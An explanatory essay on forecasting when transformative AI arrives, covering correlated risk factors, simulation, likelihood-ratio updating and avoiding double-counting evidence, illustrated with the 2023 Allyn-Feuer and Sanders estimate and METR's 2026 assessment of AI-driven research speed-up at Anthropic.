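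The steps are also not all equally necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who think robots are unnecessary to set that step to 100%, which raises the result to 0.7%. Better algorithms could also make up for a shortage of chips, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right to average over different computing needs. The list has five entries for events that would delay the milestone but no separate entry for events that would hasten it, such as a government race to build AGI.

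Readers who substitute their own figures, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite them to, may not notice that an earlier date also changes the derailment estimates. These estimates assume that the milestone, if it comes by 2043 at all, will probably come in the last five years, so even a short delay could push it past the deadline. For depressions, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply a 10% chance over 20 years by a 50% chance that the delay would be decisive, which gives the 5% in the table. A reader who expects the milestone around 2033 has to change both numbers, because only depressions in the first ten years count and the delay would have to last a decade. If she raises the first five estimates and leaves the last five alone, she combines her own date with risks calculated for a much later one.

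#### How the inputs look now

The estimate belongs to 2023, and several of its inputs have changed a great deal. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about $16 billion a year and called growth of 50% a year "blistering". Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports data-centre revenue of $89 billion in a single quarter, which is about 22 times the 2023 rate. At 50% a year, Nvidia would have needed until late 2030 to get there. (Part of the increase reflects higher prices.)

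Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that a single company could raise $100 billion for AGI before it was clear that the investment would pay off. The four largest cloud companies now plan to spend an average of about $180 billion each in 2026 alone. That makes the chips and power step look more likely than it did, although the memory and grid shortages described earlier are the kind of obstacle they had in mind.

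The third step has the lowest estimate, 16%. It relies on a calculation that human-level AGI would have cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware, based on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of about five hours, and Anthropic sells it at prices that individual programmers pay, so software work of that length evidently doesn't need $1 million of computing an hour. The milestone covers nearly every job, and other jobs could still cost more, but a forecaster writing today would need a different argument for an estimate as low as 16%.

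The second step has moved less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AI to learn quickly where a computer can simulate the task and check the result, and slowly where the feedback comes from the real world. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning. Models have improved greatly at coding, which a computer can check, but that improvement is weaker evidence about jobs such as caring for patients.

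"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" correctly predicted that regulatory slowdowns would become more likely as AI grew more capable, though the slowdowns of 2026 lasted only weeks. Changes since the paper was published don't prove its 0.4% estimate wrong, since 2043 is still 17 years away, but they make it too outdated to use as a current forecast.

### Lists of things that could go wrong

A forecaster with a list of possible derailments usually wants the chance that at least one happens. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a once-a-century event has about an 18% chance of happening within 20 years, and that the chance of at least one of five such events is 63%. They get 63% by treating the events as independent. If the events always happened together, the chance of at least one would be 18%.

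Real disasters fall in between. A major war could cause a depression and cut off chip exports, so the forecaster has already counted some of the worlds with a depression under war. A forecaster who ignores this positive dependence will overstate the chance that at least one disaster happens and understate how bad things are when one does.

The next table compares three kinds of list. Its last row is an invented example of three research approaches, any one of which would be enough to reach the milestone.

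| List | What she wants to know | If independent | If always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five conditions, 70% each | Chance that all hold | 17% | 70% |
| Five disasters, 18% each | Chance that at least one happens | 63% | 18% |
| Three research approaches, 40% each | Chance that at least one works | 78% | 40% |

Ignoring positive dependence understates the milestone's probability in the first two rows and overstates it in the third. So before correcting for dependence, the forecaster has to work out whether her entries are obstacles or alternative routes.

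The correction would change the 2043 estimate only slightly, because the first five steps account for most of its low value. The probabilities of the last five steps multiply to 38%, the chance of avoiding every derailment. If the derailments coincided as much as their probabilities allow, that chance would be 70%, and the final result would rise from 0.4% to 0.7%.

Long lists of this kind have another weakness, unrelated to dependence. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, by TFD, explains that someone who slightly overestimates each of many possible causes will greatly overestimate the chance that at least one occurs. Suppose ten independent derailments each have a 3% chance, but a forecaster estimates 6% for each. She will put the chance of at least one at 46% instead of 26%. According to the post, people rarely do this calculation explicitly. They say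 that "the case for X is disjunctive", meaning that X could happen in many ways, and rely on the number of ways to persuade.

### Simulating the forecast

With two or three factors, the forecaster can work out every combination by hand. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, and some of her inputs, such as the doubling time, can take any value in a range. A simulation handles both by drawing possible futures at random, which she can do in a spreadsheet:

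1. Draw the baseline. Pick a doubling time and a distance to the milestone from the ranges she considers plausible. To avoid double counting, the baseline has to describe a world in which none of the listed factors happens.
2. Draw the common causes, such as whether investors lose confidence or a major war begins, and when.
3. Draw the factors. For each one, use its probability given the common causes in that run. If investors have lost confidence, for example, use the higher chance of a cut in chip orders.
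4. Combine the factors within each channel. If both chips and electricity are short, let the scarcer one set the amount of computing power. Then work out the overall growth rate for each month.
5. Move forward month by month until AI reaches the milestone, and write down the date. Factors that depend on progress, such as a pause after an alarming test result, belong in this step, since their probability should rise with the capability that AI has reached in that run.
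6. Repeat the process 10,000 times and sort the dates. The median lies halfway down the list, and the 80% interval runs from the 1,000th date to the 9,000th. If some runs never reach the milestone, put them at the end.

The order matters. If she draws the factors first, each from its overall probability, the common causes can no longer link them.

Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

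The baseline is again 32 months. Investors have a 25% chance of losing confidence. If they do, companies have a 70% chance of halting new data centres and a 70% chance of cutting research staff. If they don't, the chance of each is 10%. Each therefore has a 25% chance overall. Either one halves the growth rate from month 12 onward, and both together reduce it to a quarter of its original value.

| Arrival | With the common cause | If she draws the factors independently |
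|---|---|---|
| Month 32 | 63% | 56% |
| Month 52 | 24% | 38% |
| Month 92 | 13% | 6% |
| Average | Month 44.6 | Month 43.3 |

The averages are close, but the chance of the worst outcome doubles. The 90th percentile moves from month 52 to month 92, so a planner asking how late the milestone could plausibly be would get a very different answer. Each slowdown alone adds 20 months, but both together add 60. Adding up the average delays ignores this interaction and gives month 42.

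#### When the common cause has no name

Sometimes she believes that factors are related but can't name the reason. She can then give each factor a hidden score,

Xᵢ = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ,

where Z is a random number that all the factors share in one run, and eᵢ is a separate random number for each factor. Both come from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The correlation between any two scores is ρ. A factor with a 30% chance happens whenever its score falls below −0.52, since 30% of a standard normal distribution lies below that point.

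With ρ = 0, two such factors both happen in 9% of runs. With ρ = 0.5, they both happen in about 16%, and each still happens in 30%. This method links very rare events only weakly, even when ρ is fairly high, so for wars and financial crises it is better to name the cause and draw it directly.

#### Inputs that share an assumption

A simulation can link many variables and still treat its inputs as unrelated. One example is Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI begins to transform the economy. Davidson designed the model while at Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the institute coded it and published a Monte Carlo analysis, a simulation with repeated random draws. According to the notes in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the model covers the world economy, software and hardware research, and AI training.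 In the model, as AI automates more human thinking, it speeds up the research that improves AI.

Feedback of this kind links the results within each run, so a run with faster automation will also have faster research without the modeller having to specify a correlation. But the equations can't link their own inputs. The most important input, according to the same notes, is the "FLOP gap", which is roughly how many times more computing power AI training uses at the end of the takeoff than at its start. Someone who thinks human work is hard to automate may choose both a large gap and a high requirement for the first stage. Drawing the two independently would produce many runs that combine a pessimist's figure for one with an optimist's figure for the other, and their effects would partly cancel out.

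The cancelling gets stronger as the number of inputs grows. If n inputs each add a standard deviation of s to the arrival date, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the date is

s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)).

If ten inputs each contribute a standard deviation of one year, the combined standard deviation is 3.2 years when they are independent and 6.1 years when each pair has a correlation of only 0.3. A reader should therefore check whether such a model draws its inputs independently before relying on the width of its interval. Independent draws are defensible when the inputs come from separate measurements, but much less so when one person chose all of them.

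#### Checks on the simulation

The forecaster should count how often each factor occurred in the runs and compare that frequency with the overall probability on her list. If chip orders fall in 30% of runs and she had written 22%, her conditional probabilities don't fit her overall estimate. As with cross-impact analysis, she should then lower the probability that orders fall when the cause is absent.

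The forecaster should also rerun the simulation treating all the factors as independent. If the median and the interval hardly change, she can stop refining the links between factors and work on the baseline instead. If they change a lot, she should publish both versions so readers can see how much the forecast depends on her assumptions about those links.

More runs won't make up for poor inputs. With 10,000 runs, random error in a probability near 10% is only about 0.3 percentage points. The probabilities she typed in could easily be wrong by ten points or more, so reporting the result to a tenth of a percent would be misleading.

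## Counting each piece of evidence once

When a new benchmark result, company figure or forecast from someone else arrives, the forecaster has to decide how much of it she has already counted and how far it should move her combined distribution. Repeats are easy to miss. In early November 2026, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried largely the same article about METR's assessment of Anthropic's data, so together they count as one piece of evidence.

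### Updating by likelihood ratios

Updating is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A piece of evidence E multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable E is if the milestone arrives by date t with how probable it is if the milestone doesn't:

new odds = old odds × P(E | T ≤ t) / P(E | T > t).

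Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't move the forecast, however impressive it looks.

Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

A forecaster gives the milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. She then sees signals that are each twice as likely if it arrives by then as if it doesn't.

| What she has seen | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.25 | 20% |
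| One signal | 0.5 | 33% |
| One signal, reported three times | 0.5 | 33% |
| Three independent signals | 2 | 67% |

If she mistakes the three reports for three signals, she ends up at 67% when she should be at 33%.

Most real cases fall in between, so she has to judge each new piece of evidence given what she already knows. The ratio for a second piece is

P(E₂ | T ≤ t, E₁) / P(E₂ | T > t, E₁).

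Once she knows about METR's report, a newspaper article about it is about equally probable whether the milestone comes early or late, so the article's ratio is close to 1. If another evaluator analysed the same data with different methods and reached the same result, the ratio for that result might be 1.3, which would raise her probability from 33% to 39%.

Two good measurements often agree because both track the truth, and this agreement is not a problem. The forecaster should worry about sources that would still agree if they were wrong.

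### How many sources a group is worth

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how much a group of overlapping sources is worth. If n sources have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Five sources correlated at 0.5 are worth 5/3, or 1.7.

| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | Upper limit |
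|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A group of correlated sources is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand sources are worth less than two independent ones. Adding a sixth source of the same kind to the group of five adds the equivalent of only 0.05 independent sources, while adding an equally accurate source with unrelated errors adds 1. A forecaster should therefore look for a different kind of evidence before reading another opinion of the same kind.

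The formula assumes that all the sources estimate the same quantity, that their errors are normally distributed around zero with the same spread, and that every pair has the same correlation. Arrival dates break the normality assumption because their distribution is lopsided (the logarithm of the remaining time fits better). The formula also can't detect a bias that all the sources share. Nobody can measure ρ for a handful of AI forecasts, so the result is a rough guide. Trying a low and a high value of ρ usually shows whether six agreeing methods count as closer to five independent sources or to one.

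### Why people count repeats

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested whether people correct for overlap when they have everything they need to do so. Participants estimated an unknown number and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent signal about the number.

- In one group, participants saw the four signals separately.
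- In the other, they saw A's signal and three messages. Each message was the average of A's signal and one of the others. The participants knew this.

Suppose the signals are 100, 60, 40 and 40. The best estimate is their average, 60. Participants in the second group see 100, 80, 70 and 70. They can recover the original signals. For example, B's message of 80 is the average of A's signal of 100 and B's own signal, so B's signal was 60. If they average the numbers they see instead, they get 80, because A's signal has five-eighths of the weight.

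Many participants made this mistake. Answers tended to cluster near the correct estimate or near the estimate that ignores the overlap completely, with fewer in between, so the typical error was overlooking the overlap rather than correcting too little for it. Most participants could do the arithmetic. They did much better when the task was simpler, and when the researchers directed their attention to the overlap and the original signals.

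A forecaster can direct her own attention the same way by noting next to each piece of evidence which data it came from.

Asking several language models for a date creates the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The study didn't measure errors in forecasting, but it is a good reason not to treat ten models' answers as ten independent opinions.

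### METR's report on Anthropic

The clearest recent case began on November 5, 2026, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks on it, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews.

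The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models grew before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
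| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise its staff) |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

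The rows also share data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure (1.9) is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 documentation (1.7) because METR included newer, unreleased models. Both figures come from the same series, so treating them as two findings counts that series twice.

#### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Brinsa reports that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

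METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but steady growth in computing power can still account for part of the earlier rate.

Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two estimates into a single figure, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. One simple way to get this figure is to subtract the old rate of 1 from 1.9, take 80% of the difference, and add the result back to 1. The next table shows the same calculation for other values that METR considers possible, and for a case in which AI caused only half of the acceleration.

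| Overall pace | AI caused 50% | AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 times | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi. If the overall pace is at the low end of METR's range, he was right and there was little new information. The 1.7 is a reasonable central figure, but a forecaster who treats it as known ignores most of the uncertainty METR described.

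#### METR's doubts

METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high. Factors other than AI may have mattered more than it thinks. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress on them may not carry over to open-ended work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. The 1.4 for all developers fits that explanation, although METR notes that Anthropic might instead tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors.

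The estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates rose again recently, automating more research could speed up progress further, and the index has at times underestimated real-world effects. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

Not everyone on the team agreed with the doubling. During talks with Anthropic, one member had received and declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

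#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in the Indian Express, accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

Zvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That is possible, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its overall judgment of "about twice" already takes into account everything its staff saw, so a reader who accepts it and then shortens her forecast a little more because of the hidden evidence counts that evidence twice.

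### Where the November forecasts got their inputs

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published several ways of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), all assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader can trace each method back to its data to judge how much evidence the methods' agreement provides.

| Method | Main input | Where the input comes from | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
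| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the speed-up | AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times | METR's report | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of research taste (the ability to choose good experiments) | Recent pace of AI progress | METR's report; parameters checked against the filtered model | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per index point | The present speed-up and, in one version, staff reports | METR's report; Anthropic staff | July or December 2027 |
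| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Share of research tasks at each level of automation | Anthropic's own graph | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in labour productivity | Self-reported productivity | Anthropic staff | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumption that software can sustain its own progress | Theory | Some time in 2027 |

Three of the six methods use METR's estimate of the speed-up or the pace behind it. Two others use figures from Anthropic or its staff. METR based its estimate on Anthropic's benchmark scores, records and interviews, so all the measurements in the table come from one company. Davidson's model has a different basis, but it gives a date only for the case in which software progress feeds on itself without more chips, so it can't be used to confirm that this case will happen.

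The methods also overlap in less obvious ways. The research taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. METR based its 80% estimate partly on interviews and surveys, so staff impressions affect the methods that use it as well as the one that uses self-reports directly.

#### How good the self-reports are

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even accurate answers would describe each person's productivity rather than the company's pace, since someone who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

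Earlier surveys had similar problems. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the company had asked its staff and how long they had spent answering. In a wider survey of 349 technical workers, METR found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times, but doubted that the real gain was as large.

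Measuring the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce, instead of relying on their opinions, removes one source of error, but the evidence still concerns the same people and comes from the same company. Kwa (2026) started from the company's statement that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that each line was as good as before, and every model he tried implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

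The automation graph has a weakness of its own, because Anthropic used its models to rate how much of the work AI was leading, as the company notes in a post on measuring the pace of AI development (September 2026).

### How much the agreement adds

One reason to take the agreement seriously is that the methods rely on different assumptions. One extends a benchmark trend in a straight line, another extends productivity exponentially, and the full model lets automation speed up further research. If the 2027 date had come from a quirk in one method, the others would probably have given very different dates. Comparing methods is a valuable check because a single assumption can change a forecast greatly, as in the AI 2027 model, where one assumption about doublings halved the predicted wait.

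The check works only for errors in the methods. If the data are wrong, every method that uses them will be wrong in the same direction. Suppose that the shared data contribute an error with standard deviation s and that each method adds its own independent error with standard deviation m. The average of n methods then has a standard deviation of

√(s² + m²/n).

More methods shrink m²/n but leave s² unchanged.

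Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

The shared data contribute an error of 9 months and each method adds 12 months of its own.

| | Standard deviation of the date |
|---|---|
| One method | 15 months |
| Six methods with shared data | 10.2 months |
| Six methods, if she treats them as independent | 6.1 months |
| Any number of methods with shared data | Never below 9 months |

In these terms, the correlation between two methods is s²/(s² + m²), here 0.36. Under Clemen and Winkler's formula, the six methods are then equivalent to 2.1 independent ones. Agreement among them justifies some added confidence, but far less than six separate findings would.

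Even the errors in the methods are not fully independent. As Lifland and colleagues themselves point out, three of the methods leave out the effect of automation on the pace of progress, so all three could give dates that are too late.

The dates also agree less closely than they seem to. Most of the methods give dates in the same calendar year, but measured from November 2026, the earliest date, February 2027, was three months away and the latest, mid-2028, was about 19 months away. That roughly sixfold difference is large for a company deciding how quickly to improve its security.

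The fastest method gave a later SAR date when Lifland and colleagues also required their model to match an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. This is because the typical run that reached 1.7 in November had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months. The extra data point tests the forecast more directly than another extrapolation from October would.

#### Evidence from outside Anthropic

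Data from other companies would help most, because an unusually slow period at Anthropic could not distort them. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This supports the claim that progress sped up, but not the claim that AI's own research caused it. The 1.4 for all developers also suggests that progress accelerated, but by less than at Anthropic alone.

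A forecaster could therefore use one ratio for the claim that progress has accelerated and another for the claim that AI is now the main cause. The evidence for acceleration comes from several sources, but most of the evidence that AI is the main cause is METR's judgment and the staff reports behind it. The forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on this second claim.

### Updating on a surprise

In August, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based distributions, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Keeping only the runs that reach 1.7 treats that speedup as certain, and METR's evidence is not strong enough to justify that.

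Example (an illustration, except for the 4%):

Suppose METR would be ten times as likely to publish an estimate like this if the AI-driven speed-up is at least 1.7 than if it is smaller. The odds then rise from 0.042 to 0.42, which takes the probability from 4% to 29%. Raising it to 90% would require a likelihood ratio of 216 instead of 10.

A forecaster could reasonably reply that the model behind the 4% may be wrong, and that she would have started higher if she had allowed for that. The same ratio of ten would raise a starting probability of 20% to 71%. But she has to justify the 20% with something she knew before the report came out. If she reasons that "METR's result shows my model was wrong, so I should have said 20%" and then applies the ratio of ten, she has counted the report twice.

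#### What forecasters could have known before

In a post on how forecasters reacted to METR's report, Zvi argues that few people should have been surprised. He writes that many of the November updates should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace. He changed his own forecast only slightly. Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before the METR report.

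Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

Anthropic's benchmark data, including METR's analysis, have a combined likelihood ratio of 4. The part Anthropic had already published has a ratio of 3.5. Two forecasters each start at 20%.

- One of them took the published part into account when it appeared and moved to 47%. METR's report adds only 4/3.5, or 1.14, and takes her to 50%.
- The other ignored the company's figures. METR's report gives her the whole ratio of 4 at once, and she also reaches 50%.

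The forecaster who moved early should barely change her forecast after the report. If she applied the full ratio of 4 again, she would reach 78%. A large change in November was therefore right only for people who had not yet counted the earlier figures.

Zvi's argument is weaker for readers who had a reason to distrust the earlier figures. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and could benefit from looking fast, so it was fairly likely to make these claims whether or not they were true. METR checked the claims against internal records without being paid, so the report adds some evidence even for someone who had read everything the company had published.

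In August, though, Anthropic's public statements seem to have erred on the low side. Its public risk report said the research speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the company had plausibly already exceeded that. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. This makes exaggeration a less likely explanation for the later figures, but the private estimate is not independent, because it came from the same company's data.

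### Forecasters who cite one another

After the report, other people's forecasts became another source of repeated evidence. Zvi's post collects changes of mind from the AI Futures Project, Paul Christiano, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others. Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

A reader who has already updated on METR's report should ask what each forecaster adds to it. A forecaster who has only read the report adds an interpretation, which has some value, especially when a careful reader reaches a different conclusion, as Zvi did. But it adds no new evidence about how fast Anthropic is progressing. A forecaster with other data, for example from inside another company, can add new evidence on that question.

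Some of the confirmations shrink a good deal once the reader traces them back:

- Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, which he described as "lining up with other methods". The AI Futures Project extended Anthropic's data on the same thing, so the two results are close to one.
- McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He oversees Anthropic's scaling policy and sees the data that METR saw. He also promised a company analysis within weeks of November 5, and a reader should count only what it adds to METR's.
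- Patrick Wood, introducing a translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, shortened his own estimate of AI's doubling time from 3.1 months to 3.0. He noted that METR uses the word "acceleration" 153 times. All 153 refer to one assessment.

Forecasters can help readers avoid double counting by publishing the date they would have given without relying on other forecasters. Otherwise a reader may count Lifland's opinion twice, once from his own forecast and again from the forecasts of people who defer to him.

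### The three anchors of August 2026

The AI Futures Project's August update is a more difficult case, because its inputs did differ. Its authors used three methods to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would need to be: one based on METR's time horizon, one on the speed-up AI gives programmers, and one on the leading AI company's revenue. Each author weighted the three methods, giving the most weight to the programming speed-up, and the model mixed the resulting forecasts.

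Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same answer "independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. A comparison between real events and the AI 2027 scenario pointed to a similar date, and he became slightly more confident.

He had better grounds for this than a reader of the November table would, because errors in METR's test tasks, surveys of programmers and company accounts would mostly have different causes. But his three methods still overlap. He chose the inputs for all of them himself, so his general view of AI progress could have influenced each one, and all three used the same model of how research speeds up. The authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards results that fit their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

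The simplest version of the programming method shows how much depends on such choices. It assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate until an Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 times today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 times for an Automated Coder. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Anthropic's staff survey had given a speed-up of 4 times, and correcting its trend for one unusually strong model gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. With those values, the wait is about nine months.

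Kokotajlo used the longer doubling time partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. This was sensible, but it means his forecast and Lifland's are not independent evidence about the programming method.

#### Why a mixture does not count agreement twice

Mixing forecasts is safer than it may look. As with conditional forecasts, the mixture averages the methods' probabilities for each date, so if all three methods give the same distribution, the mixture does too. It gets no narrower, even if all three are copies of one another. Suppose each method has a standard deviation of 12 months around the same date. The mixture also has 12 months. Treating the methods as independent measurements would cut this to 6.9 months, and with a correlation of 0.5 the right figure would be 9.8. (These numbers are invented.)

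So the August weighting did not count the agreement at all, and Kokotajlo's slight increase in confidence was a reasonable way to allow for it. He was still surprised in November. If METR is right, all three methods relied on a model that underestimated how fast AI's help with research would grow, so their agreement could not have revealed the error.

A mixture can still count evidence twice through its weights. If two methods use the same survey and a third uses revenue, equal weights give the survey two-thirds of the total weight. Suppose both survey methods give the milestone a 60% chance by 2028 and the revenue method gives 30%. Equal weights produce 50%. If the forecaster first divides the weight equally between survey and revenue, then splits the survey's half between its two methods, she gets 45%. She can still give the survey more weight because she trusts it more, but not just because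 two methods use it.

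## Checking a forecast for double counting over time

A forecaster who revises her date every few months can count the same factor three times: when she first thinks it might happen, when it happens, and when it shows up in the trend behind her baseline. She can avoid most of this by writing down what she has already counted.

### A record of the factors

Each row of the record holds one factor, with its probability, its size (how far it would move the date if it happened), its channel, the evidence she used and the date of her last change.

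Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

| Event by the end of 2028 | Probability | Size in months | Average effect | Channel | Evidence | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors cut funding for AI | 25% | 12 later | +3.0 | Computing power | Company cash flow, bond sales | December 2026 |
| AI companies cut chip orders | 30% | 10 later | +3.0 | Computing power | Suppliers' order books | December 2026 |
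| Grid connections come late | 40% | 6 later | +2.4 | Computing power | Utilities' waiting lists | October 2026 |
| A law limits large training runs | 10% | 18 later | +1.8 | Permission to train | Bills in Congress | November 2026 |
| AI speeds up research more than the baseline assumes | 40% | 10 earlier | −4.0 | Research labour | Anthropic's internal data | November 2026 |

The rows add up to an average delay of 6.2 months.

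The evidence column should name the underlying data so that she can recognise them when a new article repeats them. She should note above the table which baseline the rows adjust, its window and what it already includes, because a new baseline can make any row out of date.

### What to do when a factor occurs

Suppose the forecaster gave a 70% chance to an event that would delay arrival by 12 months. Her average arrival date already includes 8.4 months of that delay (0.7 × 12), so if the event happens, she should add only the other 3.6 months. If the deadline passes without the event, she should subtract the 8.4 months. She should also adjust for anything she learns about the size of the delay.

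| What she learns | Change in the average arrival date |
|---|---|
| The event happened and will cost 12 months | 3.6 months later |
| The event happened and will cost 18 months | 9.6 months later |
| The event happened and will cost 6 months | 2.4 months earlier |
| The deadline passed without the event | 8.4 months earlier |

In the third row something bad has happened and the date still moves earlier, because she had expected worse. (These figures are for the average. To get the new median, she has to switch to the distribution she wrote for the world in which the event happens.)

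News often arrives in stages. If rumours raise the event's probability from 70% to 90%, she adds 2.4 months, which leaves only 1.2 months to add when the event is certain.

The absence of an event is also evidence. If an event that would delay AI has a 30% chance of happening within three years and is equally likely at any time, its chance of happening by the deadline falls to 21% after one year without it and to 11% after two. A forecaster who leaves the 30% in her record counts too much delay.

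When an event happens, she should also check the rows linked to it. A funding cut, for example, might raise the chance of a cut in chip orders from 30% to 60%. She has to delete the funding row once she refits her baseline to data from the months after the cut, because the trend then includes the slower growth and keeping the row would count the delay twice.

The record gives her some feedback as well, though, as with conditional pairs, only on the world that occurred.

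### Three checks on the total

The forecaster can check for double counting by removing one factor. She sets the chance of a funding cut to zero and looks at which other rows would change. Without a funding cut, she lowers the chance of a cut in chip orders from 30% to 20%. The total falls by 4.0 months, although the funding row accounts for only 3.0. The extra month comes from cases where companies order fewer chips because they have less money. If her 12-month delay for a funding cut already includes the effect of those missing chips, she has counted that month twice. The extra month can also be legitimate, since two slowdowns together sometimes cause more delay than the sum of their separate delays, so she should review both rows before she deletes anything.

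She merges the three rows that act through computing power, which add up to 8.4 months. To do this, she covers them up and estimates how much a shortage of computing power, whatever its cause, will delay the milestone. Suppose she estimates 6 months. Her own figures give a similar average, 5.9 months, if late grid connections are independent of the other two events and only the longest delay counts when several happen. Replacing the three rows with one lowers the total from 6.2 months to 3.8.

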